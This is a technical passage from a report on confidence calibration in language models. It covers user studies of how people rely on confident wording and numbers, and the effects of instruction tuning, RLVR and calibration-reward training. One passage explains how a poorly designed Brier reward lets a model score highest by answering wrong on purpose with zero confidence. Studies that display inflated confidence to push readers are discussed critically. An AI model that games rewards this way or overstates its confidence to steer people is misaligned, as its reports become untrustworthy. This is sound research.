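| Accepting answers above a threshold computed from costs | Calibration, at least near the threshold |
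| Decisions whose stakes vary from case to case | Calibration over the whole range of thresholds |
| Passing questions on when a cheap model is unsure, with a fitted threshold | A ranking, and a second model that does better on what it receives |
| Comparing or combining the confidence of different models | Calibration of each model on the questions it receives |
| Estimating a total | Probabilities that are right on average |
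| Comparing totals between groups or periods | Probabilities that are right on average within each one |
| Reviewing an agent's finished work above or below a fitted threshold | A ranking of whole attempts |
| Predicting whether a task of many steps will succeed | Calibration for the whole task, which calibrated steps do not guarantee |
| Deciding during a task whether to call a tool or ask for help | Calibration for the event that the decision turns on |

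## Whether calibrated confidence helps the people who read it

Software applies the same rule to a confidence of 0.80 every time, but people may ignore the number, take it too literally or weigh it against what they already know. Often they get no number, only wording such as "I think" or "it's definitely". Calibrating confidence may not help readers who don't respond sensibly to it. Readers who can learn from experience how far to trust a model may not need its maker to calibrate it.

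### Confident wording across languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how the wording of a model's reply affects whether people rely on it. For each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 people bilingual in that language and English. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, half of them in English, each with only the opening of a language model's reply, such as "I think it's…". They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. Participants saw no confidence figures and, as the task is described, received no feedback.

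The researchers separately had GPT-4o answer exam questions in each language and express its certainty in words. They multiplied the share of confidently worded answers that were wrong by the share of confidently worded replies that people relied on.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a strongly worded reply | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answer was wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
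| Product ("overreliance risk") | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The product does not establish that people relied too much on the answers. Someone who accepted every strongly worded English answer from GPT-4o would be right 89% of the time, so whether a 66% reliance rate is too high depends on how much effort it takes to look things up. The evidence that people relied too much is stronger for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Its strongly worded English answers were wrong 38% of the time, and it was about equally accurate whether it sounded sure or not.

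The differences between languages matter more for calibration. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty were weak, compared with about 4% in English. But the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, probably because Japanese speakers hedge so often that they learn little from a hedge. Wording that matches a model's accuracy for one group of readers may therefore mislead another. People relied most on replies with no expression of certainty, such as "The answer is…", which is how models usually answer unless someone asks them to express doubt.

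### What the model knows and what the reader gathers

A model may have useful information about its confidence that its wording doesn't convey. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this loss in experiments with 301 people. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o mini on trivia. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's usual explanation and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They saw only words and got no feedback.

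Confidence taken from the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' estimates reached only 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models much more accurate than they were. The choice of questions probably exaggerates this overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues spread the questions evenly over levels of model confidence, which added many hard ones, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of the questions right. A reader who knew roughly how well these models do on ordinary questions would have overestimated them here.

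A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations. Each began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in a long version, a short version or a version with no reasoning. Readers' estimates rose with the confidence of the wording and the length of the explanation, but long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the version with no reasoning).

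Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, to simulate a system that uses "I am not sure" only when its confidence is low. For all three models, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones than with the usual explanations. This is good evidence that readers can use wording that reflects the model's confidence.

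Calibrated confidence did not improve people's own answers, however. On the multiple-choice questions, people also had to pick an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they picked the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is useful to someone who can look it up, ask a colleague or leave the question open, but these participants could only guess.

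### Adding a number to the answer

Stating confidence as a number avoids the ambiguity of words, and people respond to these numbers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review verdicts that the language model Qwen2.5-14B had given on eight factual claims. Each verdict came with a percentage certainty, and participants could open the two documents the model had used. They chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and received no feedback.

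People used the model's verdict 63% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50% and 47% of the time when it was below. In this experiment the stated certainty did not indicate whether a verdict was correct, because the researchers had picked claims on which the model was right equally often at high and low certainty. People still did well at telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones, using 73% of the correct ones and 36% of the incorrect ones. They seem to have done this by reading the documents, which they said they had used in 68% of their decisions, compared with 31% for the certainty figure.

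The figure was also hard to interpret. One verdict was "False" with a certainty of 31%, which on a true-or-false question would ordinarily mean that "True" was more likely. The researchers had calculated certainty from how widely the model spread its probability, so the figure did not measure the chance that the verdict was right. Software might handle such a scale after refitting a threshold, but a reader cannot tell what the number means.

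Even a confidence figure that is a real probability may help people little more than the answer alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of help on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. The puzzle experiment had 100 participants and the LSAT experiment had 80, split into groups of 20.

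| What participants saw | Correct, puzzles | Correct, LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | – |
| AI's answer and its probability for every option | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| AI's answer alone | between 53.5% and 60.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's answer and a language model's explanation | between 53.5% and 60.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, where a specialised neural network supplied the probabilities, the differences between the kinds of help were small and could easily be due to chance. On the LSAT questions, where ChatGPT-5 supplied everything, people who saw probabilities did worse than they would have by accepting every answer. Explanations helped much more, and people who read them corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues had found that explanations mostly persuaded people, whether or not the answer was right. The results may differ because anyone can check the steps of a logical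 argument, while few people can check an explanation about medicine or physics.

The puzzle experiment also suggests that people leave much of the information in the probabilities unused. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were far apart and had otherwise kept the participant's answer. The participants, who saw the same probabilities, achieved 60.5%. The researchers devised the software's rule after the experiment and used data from only 20 people, but the result still supports letting software act on confidence where it can.

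*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) varied calibration itself, which neither Warren and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues did. It used small neural networks that forecast rain or predicted whether a borrower would repay a loan. The rain experiment had 150 participants and the loan experiment had 175, divided among five versions of the forecasts. Each person saw 20 numerical forecasts, said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan, and then learned the real outcome.

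Recalibration reduced the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but it barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the forecasts and didn't change how much they said they trusted the model. This is limited evidence against calibration, because the original forecasts were off by only six to nine percentage points on average and participants answered on a five-point scale, so few answers would be expected to change. The experiment also had only 30 or 35 people for each version.

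### Overstating confidence on purpose

Nizri and colleagues suspected that calibrated forecasts have little effect because people don't take probabilities at face value. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat a stated probability $p$ as if it were

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, a value that earlier researchers had estimated for Americans, 90% feels like about 79% and 10% feels like about 17%. Someone who wants the reader to act as if the chance were 79% should therefore display 90%. Nizri and colleagues corrected the calibrated forecasts in this way, raising high probabilities and lowering low ones.

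Decisions then followed the forecasts more closely than with calibration alone in both experiments. But the measure is a correlation, and corrected forecasts are more spread out. Even if people respond to the numbers in the same way, a wider range of forecasts will usually produce a higher correlation, because the differences between forecasts are larger relative to the randomness in people's answers. The correlation was lower in a control where the same displayed numbers came with random outcomes, which shows that participants noticed when the forecasts were worthless. Showing that the correction led to better decisions would require counting the rained-off picnics and unpaid loans.

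*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) measured whether people ended up with more correct answers. Participants decided which of two art periods a painting came from, which of two cities a photo showed, whether a comment was sarcastic, or how much somebody earned. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale, then saw advice presented as an AI's, marked on the same scale, and could move the pointer again. They got no feedback on individual questions. The advice was actually the average answer of an earlier group of people, and it was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074.

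From several thousand earlier answers, the researchers trained a model of when people change their minds and by how much. They then searched for the distortion of the advice that would most improve people's final answers, according to that model. If $A$ is the log odds of the original advice, the displayed probability is

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)(\alpha|A| + \beta)}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ leaves the advice unchanged. A larger $\beta$ raises the lowest confidence that can be displayed, so with $\beta = 1$ the favoured answer always gets at least 73%. The distortion never changes which answer is favoured, but the best version was clearly overconfident.

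In new experiments with 50 people per task, the overconfident advice improved accuracy on nearly all of the four tasks in the United States. In Britain, Vodrahalli and colleagues tested only the paintings and the cities, and the advice raised final accuracy by 8.5 and 1.7 percentage points respectively.

The display helped because the advice was right more often than the people receiving it. On their own, people were right about 64% of the paintings, while the advice was right about 90% of them, yet people changed their response only about half the time. Anything that made them follow the advice more often was therefore likely to help. The gain was larger on the two tasks where the advice was best, which fits this explanation. The same push would harm the judgement of an expert who was right more often than the adviser, but Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts. They also concede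 that the display can mislead users, and they don't recommend it for practical use. Their result is a good reason to find out how readers respond to confidence before deciding how to display it, but it doesn't justify exaggerating confidence in general.

### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

These results suggest defining calibration by what the reader comes to believe. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a definition for longer texts, which contain many claims and no single confidence. A reader asks for a text $z$, reads it, and later faces a question $x$ on the same subject. The reader then forms a forecast $f(x, z)$, which gives each possible answer a probability. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated.

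A doctor might have to choose a treatment using a case report written by a model. If the report names the wrong illness with complete confidence, the doctor is likely to treat the wrong illness. If it gives one illness a 60% probability and mentions two others, the doctor can weigh the treatments against each other. If the model refuses to answer, it gives the doctor no help with the choice.

The definition also allows a proper scoring rule to be applied to prose. Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with a reward of $\log f(x,z)_y$, the log probability that the reader assigns to the correct answer $y$. They used other language models as the readers because humans would have been too slow for training. One of the resulting biographies, of a racing-car designer, states "with 75% confidence" that he worked for certain teams and includes the words "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland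 or Scotland".

Band and colleagues then had people read the model's paragraphs and make forecasts about trivia questions. These forecasts had a much lower ECE than forecasts based on paragraphs from a version of the same model trained only to be factual, and they were at least as accurate. They also covered a wide range of probabilities, so the model had not just written its average accuracy into every paragraph. The model had the same advantage with simulated readers on science and biomedical questions.

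An important condition is that readers were told to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. This isolates the effect of the text, but real readers can't ignore what they know, and calibrated confidence may not be enough for someone who knows things the model doesn't. Under this definition, whether a text is calibrated also depends on the reader. A Japanese reader who discounts hedges and an English reader who takes them seriously would make different forecasts from equivalent texts, so the same content could be calibrated for only one of them.

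Under this definition, deliberate overstatement can count as calibration. If readers treat a stated 90% as 79%, a model that writes "90%" about claims that are right 79% of the time gives them calibrated beliefs. The same text would mislead a statistician who took the number literally, and any program that extracted the number would get an inaccurate probability. A provider that serves all these readers has good reason to keep the underlying number accurate and make any adjustments in how a particular product displays it.

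### Learning to correct a miscalibrated model

People who use the same system repeatedly may learn to correct its confidence themselves. Li and Steyvers tested this in *Learning to Trust* (2026) with 200 people and a simulated AI. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour the AI picked as most numerous and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only clue, and the AI was right half the time.

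| The AI's confidence | Best cut-off for accepting an answer | Correct judgements, first ten rounds | Correct judgements, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 50%, accepting those below | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants did as well with over- or underconfidence as with the standard version. Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. If the AI states confidence $c$, the participant believes that it is right with probability $v$, where

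$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here $b$ is general trust in the AI and $w$ is how strongly the participant responds to its confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to the gap between $v$ and what happened. With the overconfident AI, average trust $b$ fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while $w$ rose from around 0.5 to nearly 3. These averages imply that people at first accepted answers above roughly 25% confidence, but by the end accepted only those above about 66%, which is close to the best cut-off.

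Reversed confidence was much harder to learn from. In that group, 44% of participants never learned to judge well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. They came to ignore confidence and guess, rather than continuing to trust high confidence. Language models can produce such reversals. In Liu's experiment with questions about popular misconceptions, the most confidently worded answers were more likely to be wrong in half of the subject categories. A user would have to notice the reversal and work out which subjects it applied to.

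Participants succeeded with the other versions largely because the AI's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well. The overconfident AI was almost never right when it stated 60% and almost always right when it stated 90%. The formulas used to generate the numbers give it an AUROC above 0.99, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models that Steyvers and colleagues studied. Even the "standard" AI was not calibrated in this report's sense, since it was right more than 99% of the time when it stated 70%. Participants therefore learned where to put a cut-off without having to learn what each number meant. People can evidently fit a threshold to labelled examples, as a developer does. But a fitted cut-off suits one set of stakes, and the experiment doesn't show that people could adjust it if mistakes became ten times as harmful.

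The results are also evidence against using Vodrahalli and colleagues' strategy over longer periods. Their participants never found out which advice was wrong. With feedback, people would probably learn to discount the exaggeration, as Li and Steyvers' participants did, and the benefit might disappear.

### Learning to judge one's own certainty

A system's confidence can also affect people's judgments when they work without it. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images and learned the correct answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw an image classifier's prediction after each, knowing that the classifier was about 94% accurate. Finally, they worked alone, without feedback.

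All participants saw output from the same classifier, in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were underconfident given the classifier's accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, most of which were below 10% or above 90%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast". The table gives the calibration term of the Brier score.

| What participants saw | Calibration term of the display | Participants' own, before | Participants' own, after |
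|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | about the same |
| Category only | – | 0.067 | about the same |

Only the miscalibrated display improved the novices' own calibration. They were right about 70% of the time but gave extreme probabilities in almost half of their judgements. A calibrated display of a 94% accurate classifier also shows many extreme probabilities, so it gave them no reason to be more careful. The miscalibrated display showed more cautious probabilities, which happened to suit people of their ability.

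The participants learned little about which cells were difficult. Accuracy rose by three or four points in every group, and their ability to tell the two kinds of cell apart improved no more with the cautious display than with the others. They had apparently just moved all their estimates towards the middle. A cautious display would presumably make novices who were already too hesitant even more hesitant.

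This experiment concerns teaching and leaves open which display would help people make decisions while they are using the classifier. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and openly labelling any version altered for teaching. A developer could provide both only after calibrating the model.

### Do users prefer confident answers?

Even if calibrated confidence helps readers, a company might avoid it because customers prefer confident answers. The evidence for such a preference is mostly indirect. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that it may explain why explanations sound more certain than the model's confidence justifies. Developers train models on people's choices between responses, and people tend to choose longer, more detailed explanations. But the researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, alongside the possibility that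 a model that has given an answer then writes an explanation to fit it. Rathi and colleagues mention a preference for certainty when they discuss earlier work, but their own experiment measured reliance, and people may rely on a confident answer without liking it more.

Warren and colleagues asked people to rate how useful the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.22 when the model's certainty was high and 4.65 when it was low. This doesn't have to mean that people like confidence for its own sake, because a reader who has to decide whether to publish a verdict has good reason to find a confident one more useful. The drop was also smaller when the explanation said why the model was unsure (from 5.15 to 4.81) than when people saw only the verdict and the percentage (from 5.07 to 4.33), so users may mind doubt less when it is explained.

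In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people rated the display of probabilities as clearer than the explanations, at 4.42 out of 5 compared with 3.50 for a language model's text. On the LSAT questions, people preferred the explanations, which also helped them most. In both of Nizri and colleagues' experiments, people trusted calibrated and uncalibrated forecasts about equally.

None of these experiments had people choose between confident and hedged versions of the same answer, let alone choose again after learning whether the answer was right. Length and a confident tone sway readers who can't check the content, which is reason to worry about training a model on quick ratings. But the evidence doesn't show that customers would reject a model whose answers included clear statements of uncertainty, with reasons.

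### When users can do the correcting themselves

People in Li and Steyvers' experiment could learn because they used the same AI many times, found out immediately whether it was right, and saw a pattern of miscalibration that never changed. A warehouse manager who sees a demand forecast every morning and the sales every evening is in a similar position. So is a programmer who runs tests seconds after a model writes the code, if the model shows its confidence.

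Suppose such a user works with model D, which assigns 0.95 confidence to a group of answers of which only 62% are right. After 20 of these answers, the user will have seen about eight mistakes instead of the expected one, and will know that something is wrong. If each mistake costs 10 dollars and each check costs 1, the mistakes will have cost about 76 dollars, while checking all 20 answers would have cost 20. Every new user pays this again, whereas the maker could recalibrate the model once for all of them.

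Smaller errors take longer to notice. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right only 75% of the time, a user who sees 20 of them still has nearly a one-in-four chance of finding 17 or more correct. With a calibrated model, the user has about a 13% chance of finding 16 or fewer correct. Twenty answers are therefore too few to tell the two models apart with much assurance, and a person who doesn't keep records will probably need many more.

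Many people who ask a chatbot questions lack all three advantages. They ask about a rash one day and a rental contract the next, and may never learn whether the answers were right, particularly if they accepted them without checking. The mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy also varies with the question. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who learned on easy questions to trust a model more than its stated confidence would trust it far too much on hard ones. These users depend on the model's maker for accurate confidence, and they need it presented in wording or a display they can understand.

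## What training does to calibration, and what it costs to restore it

Users who can't correct a model's confidence themselves depend on its developer to do so. Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts text and is often well calibrated. Later training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and works through a problem before answering, but tends to worsen its calibration. To restore calibration, the developer can recalibrate the finished model or change the training itself.

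### Why base models tend to be calibrated about answers

Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often people write each word, which doesn't obviously make its confidence in its answers calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose an explanation for how it could. They sample 50 answers to each question, group those with the same meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence in that answer.

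Suppose a base model's largest group has a share of 70% on some questions but is right on only 60% of them. The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the text that actually follows. The part of it that depends on the choice between the largest group and all other answers averages

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

If the model lowered the probability of every wording in the largest group until they totalled 60%, and raised the others to compensate, this would drop to 0.673. A miscalibrated model could therefore reduce its loss with a simple adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the largest group's share is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment based only on that share can reduce the loss.

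The rest of the explanation is a conjecture. It assumes that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This one is easy only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at a given answer. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as its final answer, it has to adjust its first word. It needs no information about whether Paris is correct. The estimate is easy to make for a short factual question and hard for a long calculation.

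The conjecture predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but it gives no reason to expect calibration when they reason step by step or after training with a different kind of loss. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on maths and factual questions, using models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and the smallest did about as well as the largest.

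This result covers only agreement among samples. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the base model Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence as a number in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model got 40% of the questions right, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.53. Pretraining had put no comparable training pressure on the model to state its confidence accurately.

### What instruction tuning and reasoning change

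Developers often begin instruction tuning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example replies using the same kind of loss as pretraining. Many then train it on people's preferences between replies. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version that also had preference training was much worse. This fits the explanation, because the preference loss is not a proper scoring rule. Other instruction-tuned models they tested were also often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

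Step-by-step reasoning instead made base models underconfident on maths. On school problems, the most common answer among the samples was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. A user who treated that share as the probability that the answer was right would underestimate the model's accuracy.

To test the condition about advance estimates, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. Each add-on had to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easy to predict tended to be well calibrated. This supports the mechanism fairly directly, though the evidence comes from one family of models on one set of school maths problems.

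### A reward that ignores doubt

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the standard way to train models to reason. The model attempts a question several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, which is the same scoring that makes benchmarks reward guessing. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p$, whatever confidence the model states. A model that always claims to be certain therefore earns as much as one that reports its uncertainty accurately.

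The reward in RLVR also pushes a model's samples towards full agreement, however likely the answer is to be right. If the most likely answer has a 60% chance of being right, the pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives it 60% of the time, but the expected reward is highest when the model gives it every time.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on 500 examples of either commonsense questions or content moderation, then tested on those datasets and on one unseen dataset for each task. Confidence was the probability of the token that gives the final answer. The table averages over model sizes and datasets.

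| Training | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, new | ECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 0.209 | 83.0% | 0.156 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.4% | 0.058 | 85.0% | 0.068 |
| RLVR | 84.1% | 0.150 | 87.9% | 0.115 |
| RLVR with a separate loss on the final token | 83.6% | 0.104 | 89.0% | 0.066 |

RLVR gave higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning but much worse calibration. A model with 84.1% accuracy and full confidence in every answer would have an ECE of about 0.16, so the models trained with RLVR had close to full confidence in every answer. Their ECE was lower than the untrained models' mainly because they got more answers right.

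The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the models with supervised fine-tuning answered immediately while the others reasoned first. Reasoning alone can make the final token useless as a measure of confidence. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the models before fine-tuning, and the final token had a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of them. When they replaced a response's reasoning with reasoning from another example that supported a different answer, the model switched to that answer at least 92% of the time, also with near certainty. The final token's probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

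RLVR could in principle improve calibration by reinforcing responses that express appropriate doubt, but these models produced almost no such responses. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore trained the final token separately, pushing it towards certainty when the answer was right and towards equal probabilities for all options when it was wrong. This improved calibration while barely reducing accuracy, as the last row of the table shows.

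Their training target is still slightly too confident, so some overconfidence would remain even if the training worked perfectly. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and there are $K$ options, the target averages $p + (1-p)/K$, which is 0.9 for a yes/no question with $p = 0.8$.

### Recalibrating without labels

Recalibration is the easiest fix, but it needs labelled questions similar to those users will ask. Simple rescaling also can't improve the ranking of answers by confidence.

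A developer who has no labels may still have the base model. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a reference for correcting the instruction-tuned model. In a simple version of the paper's example, the tuned model gives an event a probability of 10% on half of all occasions and 70% on the other half, for an average of 40%. The base model is calibrated and always gives 50%, so the event must happen half the time, and the tuned model's forecasts are too low on average. The smallest correction that brings their average to 50% adds 10 percentage points to each forecast. This lowers the Brier score by 0.01 however the events are divided between the two halves.

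Kong and colleagues' general method finds the smallest change that makes the tuned model's probabilities compatible with a calibrated reference. It reduced the tuned models' ECE by over 40% on three multiple-choice benchmarks, across three families of 8-billion-parameter models. After the correction is fitted, it works without the base model. But the method changes nothing if the two models don't contradict each other, and its guarantee weakens if the base model is miscalibrated. Customers who have access only to the finished assistant can't apply it.

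### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Damani and colleagues change the training instead. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence $c$ with each answer and subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual reward:

$$R = y - (c - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with complete certainty earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong. One given with zero confidence earns 0 either way.

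If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when $c = p$, so the model does best to report its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

The second result depends on the correctness term. Without it, the expected reward for a truthful confidence is $-p(1-p)$, and a model can earn the maximum of 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. If a developer multiplied the penalty by more than 1, a deliberate mistake could also earn more than a serious attempt at a very hard question.

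The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it fails for a similar reason. With a correctness reward of 1, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right scores $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward from abstention. Suppose a user accepts answers only above some threshold $t$. Score a right answer 1, a wrong one −1 and abstention $2t - 1$, so that answering pays exactly when the chance of being right is above $t$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score for a model that states confidence $c$ is

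$$\int_0^c (2y-1)\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2cy - c^2 = y - (c-y)^2.$$

RLCR therefore trains a model for users whose tolerance for mistakes the developer doesn't know, giving equal weight to every threshold.

A more direct approach would be to state a threshold in each training question and let the model decide whether to answer, as in the open-rubric tests that Kalai and colleagues propose. Wu and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments. The model refused about equally often at every threshold, and too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. Training the model to state its confidence, and having software compare it with the threshold, worked much better.

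### Results on familiar and new tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the answers to many questions were uncertain. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

| Model and confidence signal | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, new tasks | AUROC | ECE |
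|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

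On HotpotQA, RLCR greatly improved the model's stated confidence and lowered accuracy by about one point. But the RLVR model's token probabilities ranked the answers slightly better, and only their scale was badly off. Recalibration could have corrected most of that error without training the model further. Damani and colleagues don't report how RLCR compares with recalibrated token probabilities, so the HotpotQA results don't show that a developer with labelled examples needs RLCR.

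The case for RLCR is stronger on the new tasks, where it had the best AUROC and the lowest ECE, while RLVR had made stated confidence worse than the base model's. Even so, its ECE of 0.21 is far too high for software that treats confidence as a probability.

The advantage was smaller after training on maths. The separate classifier ranked answers to familiar problems better than RLCR did (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), and both had an ECE of 0.10. On new tasks, RLCR did somewhat better on both measures.

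Most of RLCR's calibration gain comes from its reward, though prompting the model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a number explains part of it. Giving the RLVR model the same prompt reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the discussion still reached 0.09. The discussion also lengthens responses from an average of 113 tokens to 249.

Wu and colleagues studied transfer between less similar tasks. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on maths and tested it on the obscure factual questions of SimpleQA. The AUROC rose from 0.56 in the original model to 0.70, and the calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, fell from 0.82 to 0.46. They call this a transferable "meta-skill" and point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro had about the same error. But their model got only 6% of the questions right, so an error of 0.46 means that its average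 confidence was around 50%. Training made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but left it far too high.

### When stated confidence ranks answers worse

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, report a less favourable result for RLCR. They trained three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA questions without the accompanying paragraphs, then tested them on HotpotQA and three other datasets. RLCR lowered average ECE for all three models. But it made their confidence scores worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with average AUROCs of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68, compared with 0.75, 0.79 and 0.74 for the original models.

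The two sets of figures use different signals. For the original models, Yu and colleagues measured how far 16 sampled answers agreed in meaning, while for RLCR they used the confidence stated with a single answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that RLCR damaged the models' ability to rank their answers. Damani and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after training and found that its ranking improved. Yu and colleagues do show that agreement among an original model's sampled answers can be a better guide than stated confidence that took extra training to produce.

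They propose training agreement directly, by giving each right answer an extra reward for agreeing with the model's other attempts and each wrong answer one for disagreeing with them. Suppose five of eight attempts give the right answer and three share the same wrong one. Each right attempt agrees with four of the other seven and gets an extra 4/7, while each wrong attempt disagrees with five and gets 5/7. If the three wrong answers were all different, each would get 1. This gives the model an incentive to stop repeating the same mistake, which plain RLVR does not.

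This raised the average AUROC to between 0.80 and 0.87 and gave the lowest average ECE for all three models. Most of the improvement carried over to datasets the models hadn't trained on. Sampling short answers also used fewer tokens than RLCR's longer responses. But the method needs a way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, which takes 120 comparisons per question with 16 samples. Yu and colleagues tested it only on short answers.

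### What a model learns about its own accuracy

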